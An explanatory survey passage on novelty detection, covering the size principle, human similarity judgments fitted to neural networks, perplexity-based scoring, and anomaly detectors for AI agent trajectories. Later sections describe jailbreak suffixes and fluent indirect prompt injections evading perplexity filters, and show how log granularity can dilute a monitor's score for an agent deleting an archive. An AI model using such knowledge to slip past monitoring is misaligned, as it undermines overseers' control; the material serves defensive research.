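This is the *size principle*. If the concept were the even numbers, it would be a suspicious coincidence for four random draws all to be powers of two. After one example, 16, the likelihood ratio is 8.3, so the preference for the narrow concept grows quickly with evidence. The final odds are this ratio multiplied by the person's prior odds for the two hypotheses.

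The factor of 4,800 depends on assumptions about how the examples were chosen:

| How the four examples arose | Odds factor for "powers of two" over "even numbers" |
|---|---|
| Random draws from the concept | 4,800 |
| Random draws from the concept, but with the chance of drawing n proportional to 1/n | 27 |
| Each equally likely to be a draw from the concept or a draw from all 100 numbers that proved to belong | 1,200 |
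| The learner picked the numbers and asked whether they belonged | 1 |

In the second row, small numbers come to mind more easily, so the size of a concept is the sum of 1/n over its members. That sum is 0.98 for the powers of two and 2.25 for the even numbers, so the factor, which is the fourth power of their ratio, is 27. The count of members is a reference measure, like the µ in network monitoring, and replacing it changes how narrow a concept is. The factor also changes with the range of the game. If the game runs to 1,000 and size is the count of members, the factor is (500/9)⁴, or about 9.5 million.

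The last row applies to the example that opened this discussion of novelty, in which someone was asked about 3, 5, 13 and 19 and confirmed that they were in a concept. If that person had instead picked the four numbers at random from the concept, the size principle would favour the remainder test over "primes between 3 and 19" by (7/5)⁴, or 3.8 to 1, because five numbers from 3 to 19 pass the test and seven are prime. Because someone else picked the numbers, the principle favours neither.

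People seem to take into account how examples were chosen. Fei Xu and Tenenbaum taught children and adults new words for unfamiliar objects. Learners restricted a word to the objects most like its examples when a knowledgeable teacher had chosen those examples, but not when the learners had chosen them themselves. Adults and four-year-olds also give a word a narrower meaning when its only example is an atypical member of a larger category.

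The list of hypotheses matters as much as the sampling. "Powers of two except 32" has five members, so its likelihood is (6/5)⁴, or about 2, times that of "powers of two". The likelihood of "only 2, 8, 16 and 64" is about 5 times that of "powers of two". A learner therefore settles on the powers of two only if the prior odds were strongly against these odd-looking alternatives. Those prior odds play the role that entrenchment played in the green emeralds example.

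Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths observed in 2001 that the same method connects Shepard's regions with Tversky's features. Each hypothesis becomes a feature of the numbers it contains, weighted by how well it explains the example. If the only hypotheses are "powers of two" and "even numbers", and they are equally likely at first, their weights after seeing 16 are 1/6 and 1/50. The chance that 18 is also in the concept is then (1/50)/(1/6 + 1/50), or 11%. After seeing 18, only "even numbers" is left, so 16 is certain to be in the concept. The chance depends on which number the learner saw, an asymmetry like the one Tversky found with countries, even though the learner is following the rules of probability.

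### Whose typicality?

To match human typicality judgments, a learned concept would have to vary with context rather than be a fixed region with a fixed centre. Its score for a food would have to depend on the purpose of the category, and its score for Hungary on the other countries on the list. A comparison of two items would have to depend on which one is the reference point. If the concept was learned from examples, its width would have to depend on who picked them. Fitting a single feature space to many human judgments, as the next case does, averages over these effects.

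Most studies of typicality, including Rosch and Mervis's, also average over people by ranking items by their mean ratings. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, collected similarity ratings and feature judgments about animals and politicians to estimate how many distinct versions of each concept people hold. They found at least ten to thirty versions even for common nouns, and people greatly overestimated how many others shared their own. A mean rating for "penguin" may therefore not match any one person's version of the concept.

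## Odd-one-out choices: fitting learned features to human similarity judgments

An average of many people's similarity judgments may match no one's exactly and still be useful to a designer. In one of the largest attempts to record such an average, people see photographs of three objects and pick the one that differs most from the other two, which is itself a small novelty judgment. Given a cat, a lobster and a strawberry, one person might pick the cat because the other two are red, and another might pick the strawberry because the other two are animals.

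### From choices to dimensions

Hebart, Zheng and colleagues analysed 1.46 million of these choices in *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments* (2020). They used THINGS, a database of 1,854 objects with common names in American English, and showed each object in a single photograph. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (2023), Hebart, Contier and colleagues enlarged the collection to 4.70 million choices by 12,340 people. The objects can form 1.06 billion sets of three, so people have judged fewer than one in 200 of them.

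A model fills in the rest. It describes each object by a list of numbers, one per dimension, none of them negative. The similarity S of two objects is the dot product of their lists, and the probability that c is the odd one out among a, b and c is

exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)).

A computer adjusts the numbers to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. Suppose it arrived at these:

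| | Animal | Food | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lobster | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strawberry | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The similarity is 2 between the lobster and the cat, 3 between the lobster and the strawberry, and 0 between the cat and the strawberry, so the model predicts that 71% of people pick the cat as the odd one out and 26% pick the strawberry. Hebart and colleagues get a single similarity for each pair by averaging, over all possible third objects, the chance that people would put the two objects together.

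The first 1.46 million choices gave 49 dimensions, such as "animal-related" and "colorful", and the full set gave 66. Some of the new dimensions came from splitting an old one in two, for example into "plant-related" and "green". Rotating the axes would leave every dot product the same, so the choices alone do not determine the dimensions. Requiring the numbers to be nonnegative and mostly zero does, and it also makes the dimensions easy to name. A separate check suggests that the names mean something. According to the commentary *How the mind sees the world*, people rated objects along a dimension after seeing only pictures of high and low examples, and these ratings could be used to predict people's similarity judgments for pairs of the same objects.

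People often disagree about the odd one out, which limits how accurately any model can predict their choices. If 17 of 25 people pick the same object, no single answer can match more than 68% of them. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports a ceiling of 67%, which Hebart's team estimated by asking 25 people about each of 1,000 triplets. Later samples gave 68% to 69%. The 66 dimensions predicted 64% of choices, compared with 33% for guessing.

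### Scoring a network's features

Researchers can run the same task on a neural network:

1. Feed the three photographs through the network and record its features for each, usually from the layer just before the output.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of each pair, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two feature lists.
3. Treat the most similar pair as belonging together, which leaves the third photograph as the odd one out.
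4. Count how often this agrees with the person's choice.

Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, found that three versions of CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, scored between 47% and 53% on odd-one-out choices. To see what such networks respond to, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, computed choices for 20 million triplets from an older network, VGG-16, and fitted dimensions to them. This gave 70 dimensions, compared with 68 when the same method was applied to human choices. Two experts judged most of the human dimensions to be semantic, meaning about what an object is or is for. More of the network's dimensions than the human ones were visual or a mix of visual and semantic, and four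 other networks showed the same bias.

### Reweighting features to match people

The simplest remedy leaves the network unchanged and transforms its features. Each feature list x becomes Wx + b, where the matrix W and the fixed shift b are fitted to make the human choices probable. The transformation can stretch, shrink and mix the features but cannot add information they lack. In the example above, giving "red" no weight would lower the lobster's similarity to the strawberry from 3 to 1.5. The strawberry would then be the most likely odd one out, with a probability of 57%.

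Muttenthaler and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. The *naive* transform fits the choices with only a penalty on large entries in W. The *gLocal* transform adds two constraints. One pulls W towards a matrix that scales all features equally, which would leave every comparison unchanged. The other penalises changes in which ImageNet photographs are close to each other.

Both raised CLIP's accuracy to about 60% on objects left out of the fitting. They also raised CLIP's agreement with other people's judgments of other photographs. The usual measure of this agreement is *representational similarity analysis*, which correlates people's similarities for every pair of items with the network's similarities for the same pairs. On three other datasets, the correlation for one version of CLIP rose from 0.26–0.36 to 0.64–0.73.

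However, the naive transform rearranged the features drastically. For 50,000 ImageNet photographs, it preserved the nearest neighbour of only 12%, while gLocal preserved it for 76%. Two pairs of THINGS objects show what happened to the distances:

| Pair | Original CLIP | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otter and warthog | 0.31 | 0.006 | 0.38 |
| Cat and traffic light | 0.29 | 1.38 | 0.98 |

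In the original features, the cat is slightly closer to the traffic light than the otter is to the warthog. The gLocal transform makes the cat and the traffic light 2.6 times as far apart as the otter and the warthog. With the naive transform, the ratio is about 250, so the otter and the warthog are almost at the same point.

### What happened to anomaly detection

To test whether human similarity judgments help to detect novelty, Muttenthaler and colleagues treated one class of a dataset as normal and all the others as anomalies. They scored each new image by its average cosine distance to the five nearest normal images, and repeated the test with each class as the normal one. For some datasets, they also changed the normal class between training and testing. CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, has 20 groups of five classes each. The detector was given three classes from a group as normal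 and had to accept the other two as normal in testing. For example, the training classes might be bears, leopards and lions, and the new normal classes tigers and wolves.

The table gives average AUROCs before and after the gLocal transform.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | Textures | CIFAR-100 with unseen members of the normal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, original training set | 0.95 → 0.98 | 0.92 → 0.95 | 0.74 → 0.87 |
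| CLIP, larger public training set | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.95 → 0.97 | 0.90 → 0.94 |
| ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet | 0.92 → 0.85 | 0.94 → 0.90 | 0.82 → 0.77 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 0.95 → 0.90 | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.85 → 0.84 |

Across four versions of CLIP and ten datasets, the AUROC rose in 35 of 40 comparisons. For four networks trained to classify ImageNet, it fell in 35 of 36. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe the second result as a lack of improvement, which understates the decline. They suspect that the ImageNet networks never learned the concepts people use to organise objects, and a linear transformation can't supply them.

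A control experiment repeated the fitting with wrong answers, using as the odd one out an object the person had not chosen. This did not improve CLIP and usually made it worse, so the gains seem to come from the human judgments and not merely from transforming the features.

Averaged over the ten datasets, the naive transform raised the AUROC of the first CLIP network in the table from 0.90 to 0.93 and lowered that of the second from 0.95 to 0.93. For both networks, gLocal did better than the original and the naive features. On classification from five examples per class, the naive transform lowered the two networks' accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Its agreement with people was no worse than gLocal's, so a high score on the odd-one-out task is weak evidence that the features will be useful for other tasks.

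The largest gains came where the benchmark counts unseen members of a group as normal. That suits human judgments, which keep tigers and wolves close to lions, but someone who wanted to detect the first wolf would need wolves to be far from lions. One of the other tests came closer to this case by treating a single CIFAR-100 class as the anomaly and the other 99, including the four most closely related to it, as normal. The gLocal transform still raised the AUROC of all four CLIP networks by 0.1 to 5 percentage points, but only to between 0.61 and 0.77.

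### Retraining networks on simulated judgments

Muttenthaler's group has since gone beyond reweighting. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, retrained whole networks, which takes many more judgments than people have made. They produced the extra ones in three steps:

1. They fitted a linear transformation to SigLIP, a successor to CLIP, which raised its odd-one-out accuracy from 44% to 62%. This time they fitted the estimated probability of each of the three answers, so that close calls stayed close.
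2. They used the transformed features to sort ImageNet into 500 clusters, drew 10 million triplets with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and computed SigLIP's probabilities for each.
3. They trained other networks to reproduce those probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

The results were tested on new choices from 473 people, covering three kinds of triplet. The human score in the table is how often one person agreed with the majority of the others who saw the same triplet.

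| Triplet | One person and the majority | Networks before | Networks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 62% | 36–57% | 66–69% |
| All from one category | 66% | 46–63% | 59–63% |
| Two from one class, one from another | 89% | 70–94% | up to 93% |

On triplets from three different categories, the retrained networks matched the majority better than an individual person did. These triplets had no right answer, so this doesn't make the networks better judges. They had learned an average, which usually lies closer to the majority than any one member of the group does. Two multimodal models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded, did about as well as the better networks did before retraining and clearly worse than the retrained ones.

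Retraining also improved classification. Accuracy from a single example per class improved in 32 of 40 cases, and accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that networks tend to misclassify, rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. In one network, retraining moved lizards away from plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds and closer to other animals. This would make a lizard easier to detect as novel for a detector trained on photographs of plants, but would bring it closer to the normal examples for a detector trained on photographs of mammals.

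### Language models and typicality

Language models can also make odd-one-out choices, from descriptions or pictures of the objects. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) summarises an experiment by Du and colleagues in which two early models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, judged triplets of the 1,854 objects. Fitting each model's choices gave 66 dimensions, many as easy to name as the human ones. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), E, Du and colleagues then tuned multimodal models towards the 66 human dimensions. Afterwards, the models agreed better with human similarity judgments and stayed competitive on standard benchmarks.

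Direct ratings of similarity give much the same result. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli such as colours and tones. The models' ratings correlated with people's on all six datasets and reproduced the pitch spiral, in which notes an octave apart lie close together.

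However, a model can match people's average ratings and still differ from them in which items it treats as alike. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4's ratings of sentences, including sarcasm and slang, matched people's well. But the models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other about which sentences were alike.

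Results are weaker for typicality than for similarity. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) correlated human typicality ratings with how close each item lay to its category's name in a model's features. For the fixed vector that a model stores for each word, before any context affects it, the correlation was 0.25 to 0.40 for older word-embedding models such as Word2Vec and below 0.15 for most modern text generators. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested in Italian whether models prefer "a glass tumbler is a type of glass" to the same sentence about a shot glass. The models did so less reliably for categories in which people had named more members.

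Newer models still judge events differently from people. *Hey, guess what* (2026) asked people and models which events are typical in everyday situations, and measured agreement with κ (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). Of 28 combinations of model and prompt, only GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning exceeded 0.4 for both typical and atypical events (0.43 and 0.51). A designer who replaced human ratings with a language model's would therefore get a noticeably different set of unusual events.

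### Whose similarity, and for which question

The odd-one-out scores measure agreement with a pool of online workers, who judged one photograph of each object. The objects were limited to things with American English names, which Hebart and colleagues acknowledge may bias the results. They also repeated some triplets for the same person and found 86% agreement, compared with about 68% between people. Memory probably raised the 86% figure, because the repeats came only 16 to 20 triplets later. Even so, much of the apparent noise in the pooled data is likely to be stable disagreement between individuals. Fitting one feature space to everyone's choices counts this disagreement as error.

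Similarity judgments depend on the question as much as on the people answering it. The third object in a triplet can change how similar the other two seem, and averaging over all third objects removes this effect. In Tversky's experiment, the country that seemed most like Austria depended on the third country on the list. Because the objects are drawn at random, three of them rarely have much in common, so the answers mostly reflect broad groups such as animals and vehicles. The model's similarities are symmetric by construction, while people's may not be. Judgments also differ between pictures and words. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) reports that networks combining vision and language matched similarity judgments about pictures of scenes better than text-only networks did, while both matched judgments about descriptions equally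 well.

People doing the task also never judge whether something is novel. They must pick an odd one out even from three spoons, so their choices depend only on how the similarities compare with each other. Adding the same constant to every similarity leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, but it can reverse a novelty ranking. Suppose a known item is described by (1, 0), and two new items, A and B, by (3, 0) and (1, 1). Giving every object a third dimension with the value 3 adds 9 to every dot product. If novelty is measured as cosine distance from the known item, B is more novel than A before this change and less novel after it.

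| | Cosine distance to the known item, two dimensions | With the shared third dimension |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.05 |

The two descriptions predict the same odd-one-out choices for any three objects, but B is the more novel item in the first and A is in the second. Which description a fitting method produces depends on the penalties and starting point its designers chose.

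### Items nobody has rated

Novelty detectors are meant for items that nobody has rated, so it matters how far a feature space fitted to 1,854 everyday objects generalizes. Some evidence suggests that it generalizes fairly far. The transforms worked on objects left out of the fitting, on other people's judgments of other photographs and, with CLIP, on close-ups of textures.

But the dimensions people use depend on what they are shown. *Core dimensions of human material perception* collected 1.8 million choices about 600 photographs of materials. These choices yielded 36 dimensions, including "repetitive" and many others about reflections and surface texture. Such properties matter to someone inspecting fabric or metal, but choices among objects like lobsters and traffic lights provide few examples for learning how much weight to give them.

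Fitting features to human similarity judgments can also remove differences that an inspector needs. When Muttenthaler and colleagues compared neighbouring photographs, the naive transform seemed to discard everything except meaning, while the original and gLocal features still reflected pose, colour and number. Their tests used everyday classes and textures, so they don't show how the transform would affect an anomaly that matters for safety. But a worker lying on the floor differs from one standing mainly in pose, and a packet with one tablet missing differs from a full one in number. Features that ignore pose and number would place these anomalies very close to the normal examples, even though they match human judgments about which objects are alike.

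Extending the human dimensions to new images also requires a network. THINGS participants judged one photograph per object, so they might have seen a red apple but no green one. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* therefore used CLIP to predict the 66 dimension values for every other photograph in the database. Going from a red apple to a green one is a small extrapolation. For a photograph unlike all 1,854 objects, the prediction would depend on how CLIP's features vary where there are no human judgments, and only new human choices could check it.

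## Text and action sequences: low likelihood as a sign of novelty

A language model can score how novel a text is without anyone judging which texts are alike. It splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates the probability of each token given the ones before it. If the model learned from known examples, low probabilities suggest the new text is unlike them. The same method applies to a plan or a log of actions, with steps in place of tokens.

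### Perplexity

Suppose a model reads "The committee adjourned" one word at a time and estimates a probability of 0.1 for "The", 0.001 for "committee" and 0.01 for "adjourned". A token's *surprisal* is the negative logarithm of its probability, here 2.30, 6.91 and 4.61. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the average surprisal:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_T)/T) = (p₁ × … × p_T)^(−1/T).

The average is 4.61, and its exponential, the perplexity, is 100. On average, the sentence is as hard to predict as one in which every word is picked from 100 equally likely words. A detector flags a text if its perplexity exceeds a threshold.

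Perplexity depends on the model and its training data. A contract has low perplexity under a model trained on contracts and much higher perplexity under one trained on text messages.

Perplexity also depends on the *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose a model gives a drug name a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the name is one token, its perplexity is 10,000. If the name is two tokens and the first makes the second certain, its perplexity is 100, although its probability is the same.

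Likelihood also depends on context. For example, "sincerely" is much less probable at the start of a letter than at the end. Otsu, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heavy Log Curation*, use perplexity to look for attacks in computer logs. Their model, trained on normal logs, reads a compressed summary of recent entries before it scores the current one, because the order and timing of events can reveal an attack that no single entry would.

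### Which tokens to average

*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) shows how much the averaging can matter. The data are simulated logs of an organization in which 70 workers misuse their access, for example by copying confidential files before leaving. Each worker's day becomes a text in which some tokens describe the day and the worker (the calendar, department and a simulated personality) and the others record what the worker did. A language model trained on the days of workers with no recorded misuse scores each day by the average surprisal of its tokens.

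The table gives AUROCs for the same predictions, averaged over different tokens.

| Tokens averaged | Days of misuse against everyone's normal days | Days of misuse against the same worker's normal days |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Profile only | 0.464 | 0.523 |
| Behaviour only | 0.843 | 0.851 |

A worker with an unusual profile can get a high score every day, so the profile tokens do little to identify which day was unusual. Leaving them out of the average does not remove their influence, because the model still uses them as context. When Angdembay paired a day's behaviour with another worker's profile, the surprisal of that behaviour rose, but only after the model had been trained on the logs.

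Averaging over a long text can also hide a short odd passage. If a prompt has 90 ordinary tokens of probability 0.1 and 10 odd ones of probability 0.0001, its perplexity is about 20, compared with 10 for the ordinary part alone. A ten-token window over the odd passage has a perplexity of 10,000. Taking only the maximum score, however, can miss a sequence of log messages that is abnormal as a whole even though every message in it is ordinary. *ContraLog* (2026), a detector for log files, therefore combines mean and maximum scores.

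### Strings and meanings

Perplexity depends on wording, so the same statement looks more novel in rare words than in common ones. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) describes a related problem in multiple-choice tests, where different strings for one concept, such as "computer" and "PC", divide its probability between them.

Suppose that after "She wrote the letter on her" a model gives "typewriter" a probability of 0.30, "computer" 0.20 and "PC" 0.15. "Typewriter" is the most probable word, but she more probably used a computer, because "computer" and "PC" together have a probability of 0.35. Replacing "computer" with "microcomputer", which might have a probability of 0.0001, would raise the surprisal from 1.6 to 9.2 nats without changing what she did.

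One remedy is to add up the probabilities of all strings with the same meaning. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this cannot change the top answer to a multiple-choice question if the strings not listed as answers have less total probability than the gap between the top two answers. A novelty score can still change a lot in that case. Even if the other strings hold only 5% of the probability, adding them could raise a meaning from 0.0001 to about 0.05, making a very surprising statement look fairly ordinary. Someone must also decide which strings mean the same, which is a choice of representation.

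### Summaries and translations of unfamiliar text

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, compared perplexity with distances in a model's features. They trained a model to summarize BBC news articles, then gave it articles and conversations from other sources. They measured the perplexity of each summary the model wrote, given the input.

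For the distances, they averaged the model's internal features over all the tokens of a summary and computed the Mahalanobis distance from the summaries used in training. They also tried a *relative* distance, which subtracts the distance from a background of summaries that the model wrote for 10,000 general web pages. Apart from constants, this is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so the web pages play the role of the reference distribution µ. (A correction for images, described in the next section, gets its background from a file compressor.)

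The table gives the AUROC for telling each source from BBC articles.

| Source | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 0.665 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Informal stories on Reddit | 0.909 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Casual chats | 0.851 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

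Perplexity did reasonably well on conversations but was worse than guessing on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. The model usually assigned higher probability to summaries of those articles than to summaries of BBC articles.

On translation from English to French, perplexity scored between 0.34 and 0.66 on nine test sets. The relative distance, computed this time from the input sentences, scored at least 0.80 on eight of them but only 0.39 on legal texts. Although legal texts were a new subject for the model, they shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did (49% of distinct words). Ren and colleagues think this overlap may explain the low score.

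Replacing the background for the translation test with sentences from the web pages gave very similar results. This is encouraging, but both backgrounds are broad collections of web text, so the test is only weak evidence of how a narrower background would perform.

Perplexity was more useful for predicting how good a summary is. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.26 on BBC articles and 0.07 on casual chats. Over all the rated sources, the correlation was 0.30 for perplexity alone, 0.39 for the relative distance, and 0.42 for the two combined.

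### Filters for unusual prompts

Some attacks on chatbots add a string of gibberish to a harmful request. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested whether perplexity could detect them. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a standard list of harmful requests written in plain English. The filter caught at least 99% of the prompts with gibberish on all five chatbots they tried. Because of where they set the threshold, it let through every harmful request in the list, so it detects odd wording and not harm.

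Jain and colleagues also ran the filter on ordinary instructions. Depending on which chatbot computed the perplexity, it flagged 3% to 11% of them when it scored whole prompts and 2% to 16% when it scored windows of ten tokens. They consider it untenable to refuse about one harmless request in ten, but they think the filter could help decide which prompts need a closer look.

Later results are less favourable. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that perplexity varies so much between prompts that any single threshold gives many false alarms or many misses. Google's report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a perplexity filter on text that a chatbot retrieves from emails and calendars, with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless text. The strongest attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Such filters can miss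 malicious text that is fluent, because fluent text doesn't have high perplexity.

### Text that is too probable

The most probable text can be rare, yet under perplexity it counts as the most normal. Suppose a model produces A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, independently each time. The most probable string of 100 letters is all A's, but it turns up only once in about 38,000 strings, because nearly every string contains some B's. Any particular string with ten B's is billions of times less probable than all A's, but there are 17 trillion such strings, and together they make up 13% of what the model produces.

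Information theorists call the strings whose average surprisal is close to the expected value the *typical set*. The string of all A's is outside it here, because its perplexity is 1.11, well below the expected 1.38.

Repetition has the same effect in real text. If a ten-token sentence has a perplexity of 50 the first time and the next nine copies have a perplexity of 1.1, the whole passage has a perplexity of 1.6, which is lower than almost anything a person would write. The summarization model that Ren and colleagues trained on BBC articles often summarized CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted", a sentence that is common on news sites but useless as a summary.

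The problem also affects scores for behaviour. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) scores AI agents' choices in psychology experiments by their average log probability under a model of human choices. If people choose one option 70% of the time, an agent that always chooses it gets an average of −0.36, while an agent that varies exactly as people do gets −0.61. The first agent looks more human by this score, although no group of people behaves like it.

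A detector can instead flag texts whose perplexity is far above or below average. This catches the repeated sentence, but it also flags standard greetings and legal boilerplate, which are supposed to be predictable. For continuous data, a reversible change of coordinates can also defeat this kind of test, as in the particle collision example.

### One plan, logged in different ways

To score a plan, a detector needs a model of past behaviour that assigns a probability to each step, given the steps before it. The probability of the whole plan is the product of these probabilities.

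Suppose a company has an AI assistant prepare a monthly report. The assistant opens the sales folder, which it does in half of all runs, and then deletes the archive, which it does in one in a thousand of the runs in which it opens that folder. This two-action plan has a probability of 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005 and a perplexity of 0.0005^(−1/2), or about 45.

A more detailed log might record the same plan as ten steps, adding entries such as connecting to the server and checking the password. If the eight extra steps always happen, they have probability 1 and the product is still 0.0005, but the perplexity is 0.0005^(−1/10), or about 2.1. A detector with a threshold of 10 flags the first log but not the second.

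The total probability also changes if the log records more free choices. Suppose each of the eight extra steps is a choice among four equally common options, such as four identical servers. The table compares the plan with an ordinary one in which the second step, like the first, has probability 0.5.

| How the log records a plan | Deleting the archive: probability | Perplexity | Ordinary plan: probability | Perplexity |
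|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 1 in 2,000 | 45 | 1 in 4 | 2.0 |
| Ten steps, eight certain | 1 in 2,000 | 2.1 | 1 in 4 | 1.1 |
| Ten steps, eight free choices | 1 in 131 million | 6.5 | 1 in 262,144 | 3.5 |

An ordinary plan logged with its free choices is less probable than a deleted archive logged in two steps, so neither the total nor the average can be used to compare plans across different logs. Within each row, however, the ordinary plan is exactly 500 times as probable as the plan that deletes the archive. The ratio stays the same because the extra detail is identical for both plans and cancels, as the slope of a coordinate change did in the ratio for particle collisions.

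Using the least probable step as the score avoids the dilution, since that step has probability 0.001 in all three logs. But if a log splits the deletion into three steps of probability 0.1 each, no single step stands out. Longer logs also have more chances to contain a rare step. If 1% of normal actions fall below the threshold, a run of 10 normal actions triggers an alarm 10% of the time, and a run of 100 does so 63% of the time. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025), on robots that spread out over an area, corrects for length by comparing the number of rare actions with the number expected for a sequence of that length. It also uses the average log probability.

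*Graph Enhanced Trajectory Anomaly Detection* (2025) scores movements through a network and gives less weight to a step when the model spread its probability over many options. For example, taking one of 20 equally popular exits from a junction has a probability of 0.05, as does taking an exit that 5% of drivers choose while the other 95% go straight on, but only the second choice is informative about the driver.

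For an AI agent, even the probability of a single action is hard to calculate, because many replies and chains of reasoning can lead to the same action. *mini-psych-agent* points out that the probability has to be summed over all of them. Suppose an agent's reasoning favors a refund half the time, and the agent issues one with probability 0.99 when it does and 0.01 when it doesn't. The overall probability of a refund is 0.5, but a detector that looks at only one chain of reasoning gets 0.99 or 0.01.

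### Anomalies in the work of AI agents

Recent detectors for AI agents mostly learn from normal *trajectories* (the sequences of steps in a task), and often from artificial anomalies, rather than computing the likelihood of a plan. The definition of a step varies between detectors.

*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a thought, the action that follows it and the resulting observation as one step. *TraceAegis* (2025) records each tool call with its input, output and position in the order. It leaves out the agent's reasoning, because a company that monitors someone else's agent often can't see it. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) uses two collections, one of commands in plain English and one of structured tool calls.

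| Detector | Normal examples | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | expert runs that another model had checked for sound reasoning | F1 of 0.82 |
| Advani | harmless plans from two benchmark collections | F1 of 0.88 and 0.94 |
| *TraceAegis* | labelled templates for each scenario | F1 above 0.94 |

*F1* combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found. The results come from different test sets, so they can't be compared.

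Advani first tried the simplest approach, averaging the embeddings of all the steps and looking for outliers. The best of three standard methods reached an F1 of 0.69, barely above the 0.67 obtained by flagging everything in a set that is half anomalies. Averaging had diluted the odd steps, as it did the odd tokens in a long prompt. The final detector processes the steps in order and checks the plan against the task. It does much better, but its F1 still falls from 0.96 on plans of two to five steps to 0.87 on plans of eleven or more.

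Its test also relies on artificial anomalies. GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, added one to three unsuitable steps to each normal plan, such as searching for new apps in the middle of a request about a phone contract. Advani acknowledges that this risks circularity. The detector found 86% and 92% of the real failures in two outside collections, but those collections contain no normal plans, so its false alarm rate there is unknown. False alarm rates can be high. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) mentions a detector trained on 35,000 artificial traces that wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless ones.

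Mistakes in preparing data can also inflate the scores. When Otsu and colleagues repeated the tests of an earlier log detector, they found that the files still had a plus sign at the end of every malicious line. One of the detector's filters worked much worse once they removed the plus signs.

Liu and colleagues count a trajectory as anomalous if the agent reaches its goal by a longer route than necessary, such as by cleaning the same object twice. Likelihood would miss this kind of anomaly when the repetition is predictable. An agent stuck in a loop, for example, might get a very normal perplexity score. Their definition also depends on how actions are logged, because route length is counted in steps and merging two tool calls into one entry shortens the route. Their detector named the right step and gave a roughly matching description of the error in 54% of cases, compared with under 10%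 for general-purpose models without special training. On household tasks, which were not in its training data, it detected anomalies as well as before but located only 38% of them.

### Scoring consequences

In all of these methods, two plans with the same outcome can get different scores. Some newer systems try to judge the outcome itself. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to predict what an action will do, immediately and later in the task, before a computer-using agent carries it out. In its example, an agent gets a project running by upgrading the system's copy of the programming language Python, but the upgrade breaks other services that rely on the old version.

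Chen and colleagues' model checks the predicted consequences against written policies rather than past consequences, and the agent must revise any action that breaks too many policies. *DreamGuard* (2026) replaces the written prediction with a small network that updates an estimate of risk after each step, which takes much less compute. Both methods therefore score danger rather than novelty, so they should pass a harmless action that nobody has ever taken and flag a common but dangerous one.

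*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2026) tested this approach with four language models. In office-type computer tasks, blocking actions that were predicted to break the rules made all four models follow the rules more often, by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but three of them completed less of their work. In simulated household tasks, the share of tasks completed safely rose for only one model. With the checks, token use was about six times as high in the computer tasks and three times as high in the household tasks.

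Predictions also got worse further ahead, with distance measured in logged actions rather than time. Three actions might cover one minute in one log and one second in another. More troubling, some of the safety gains remained when the researchers deliberately corrupted the predictions. In those cases, the agents may have become more careful because they received a warning, regardless of its content.

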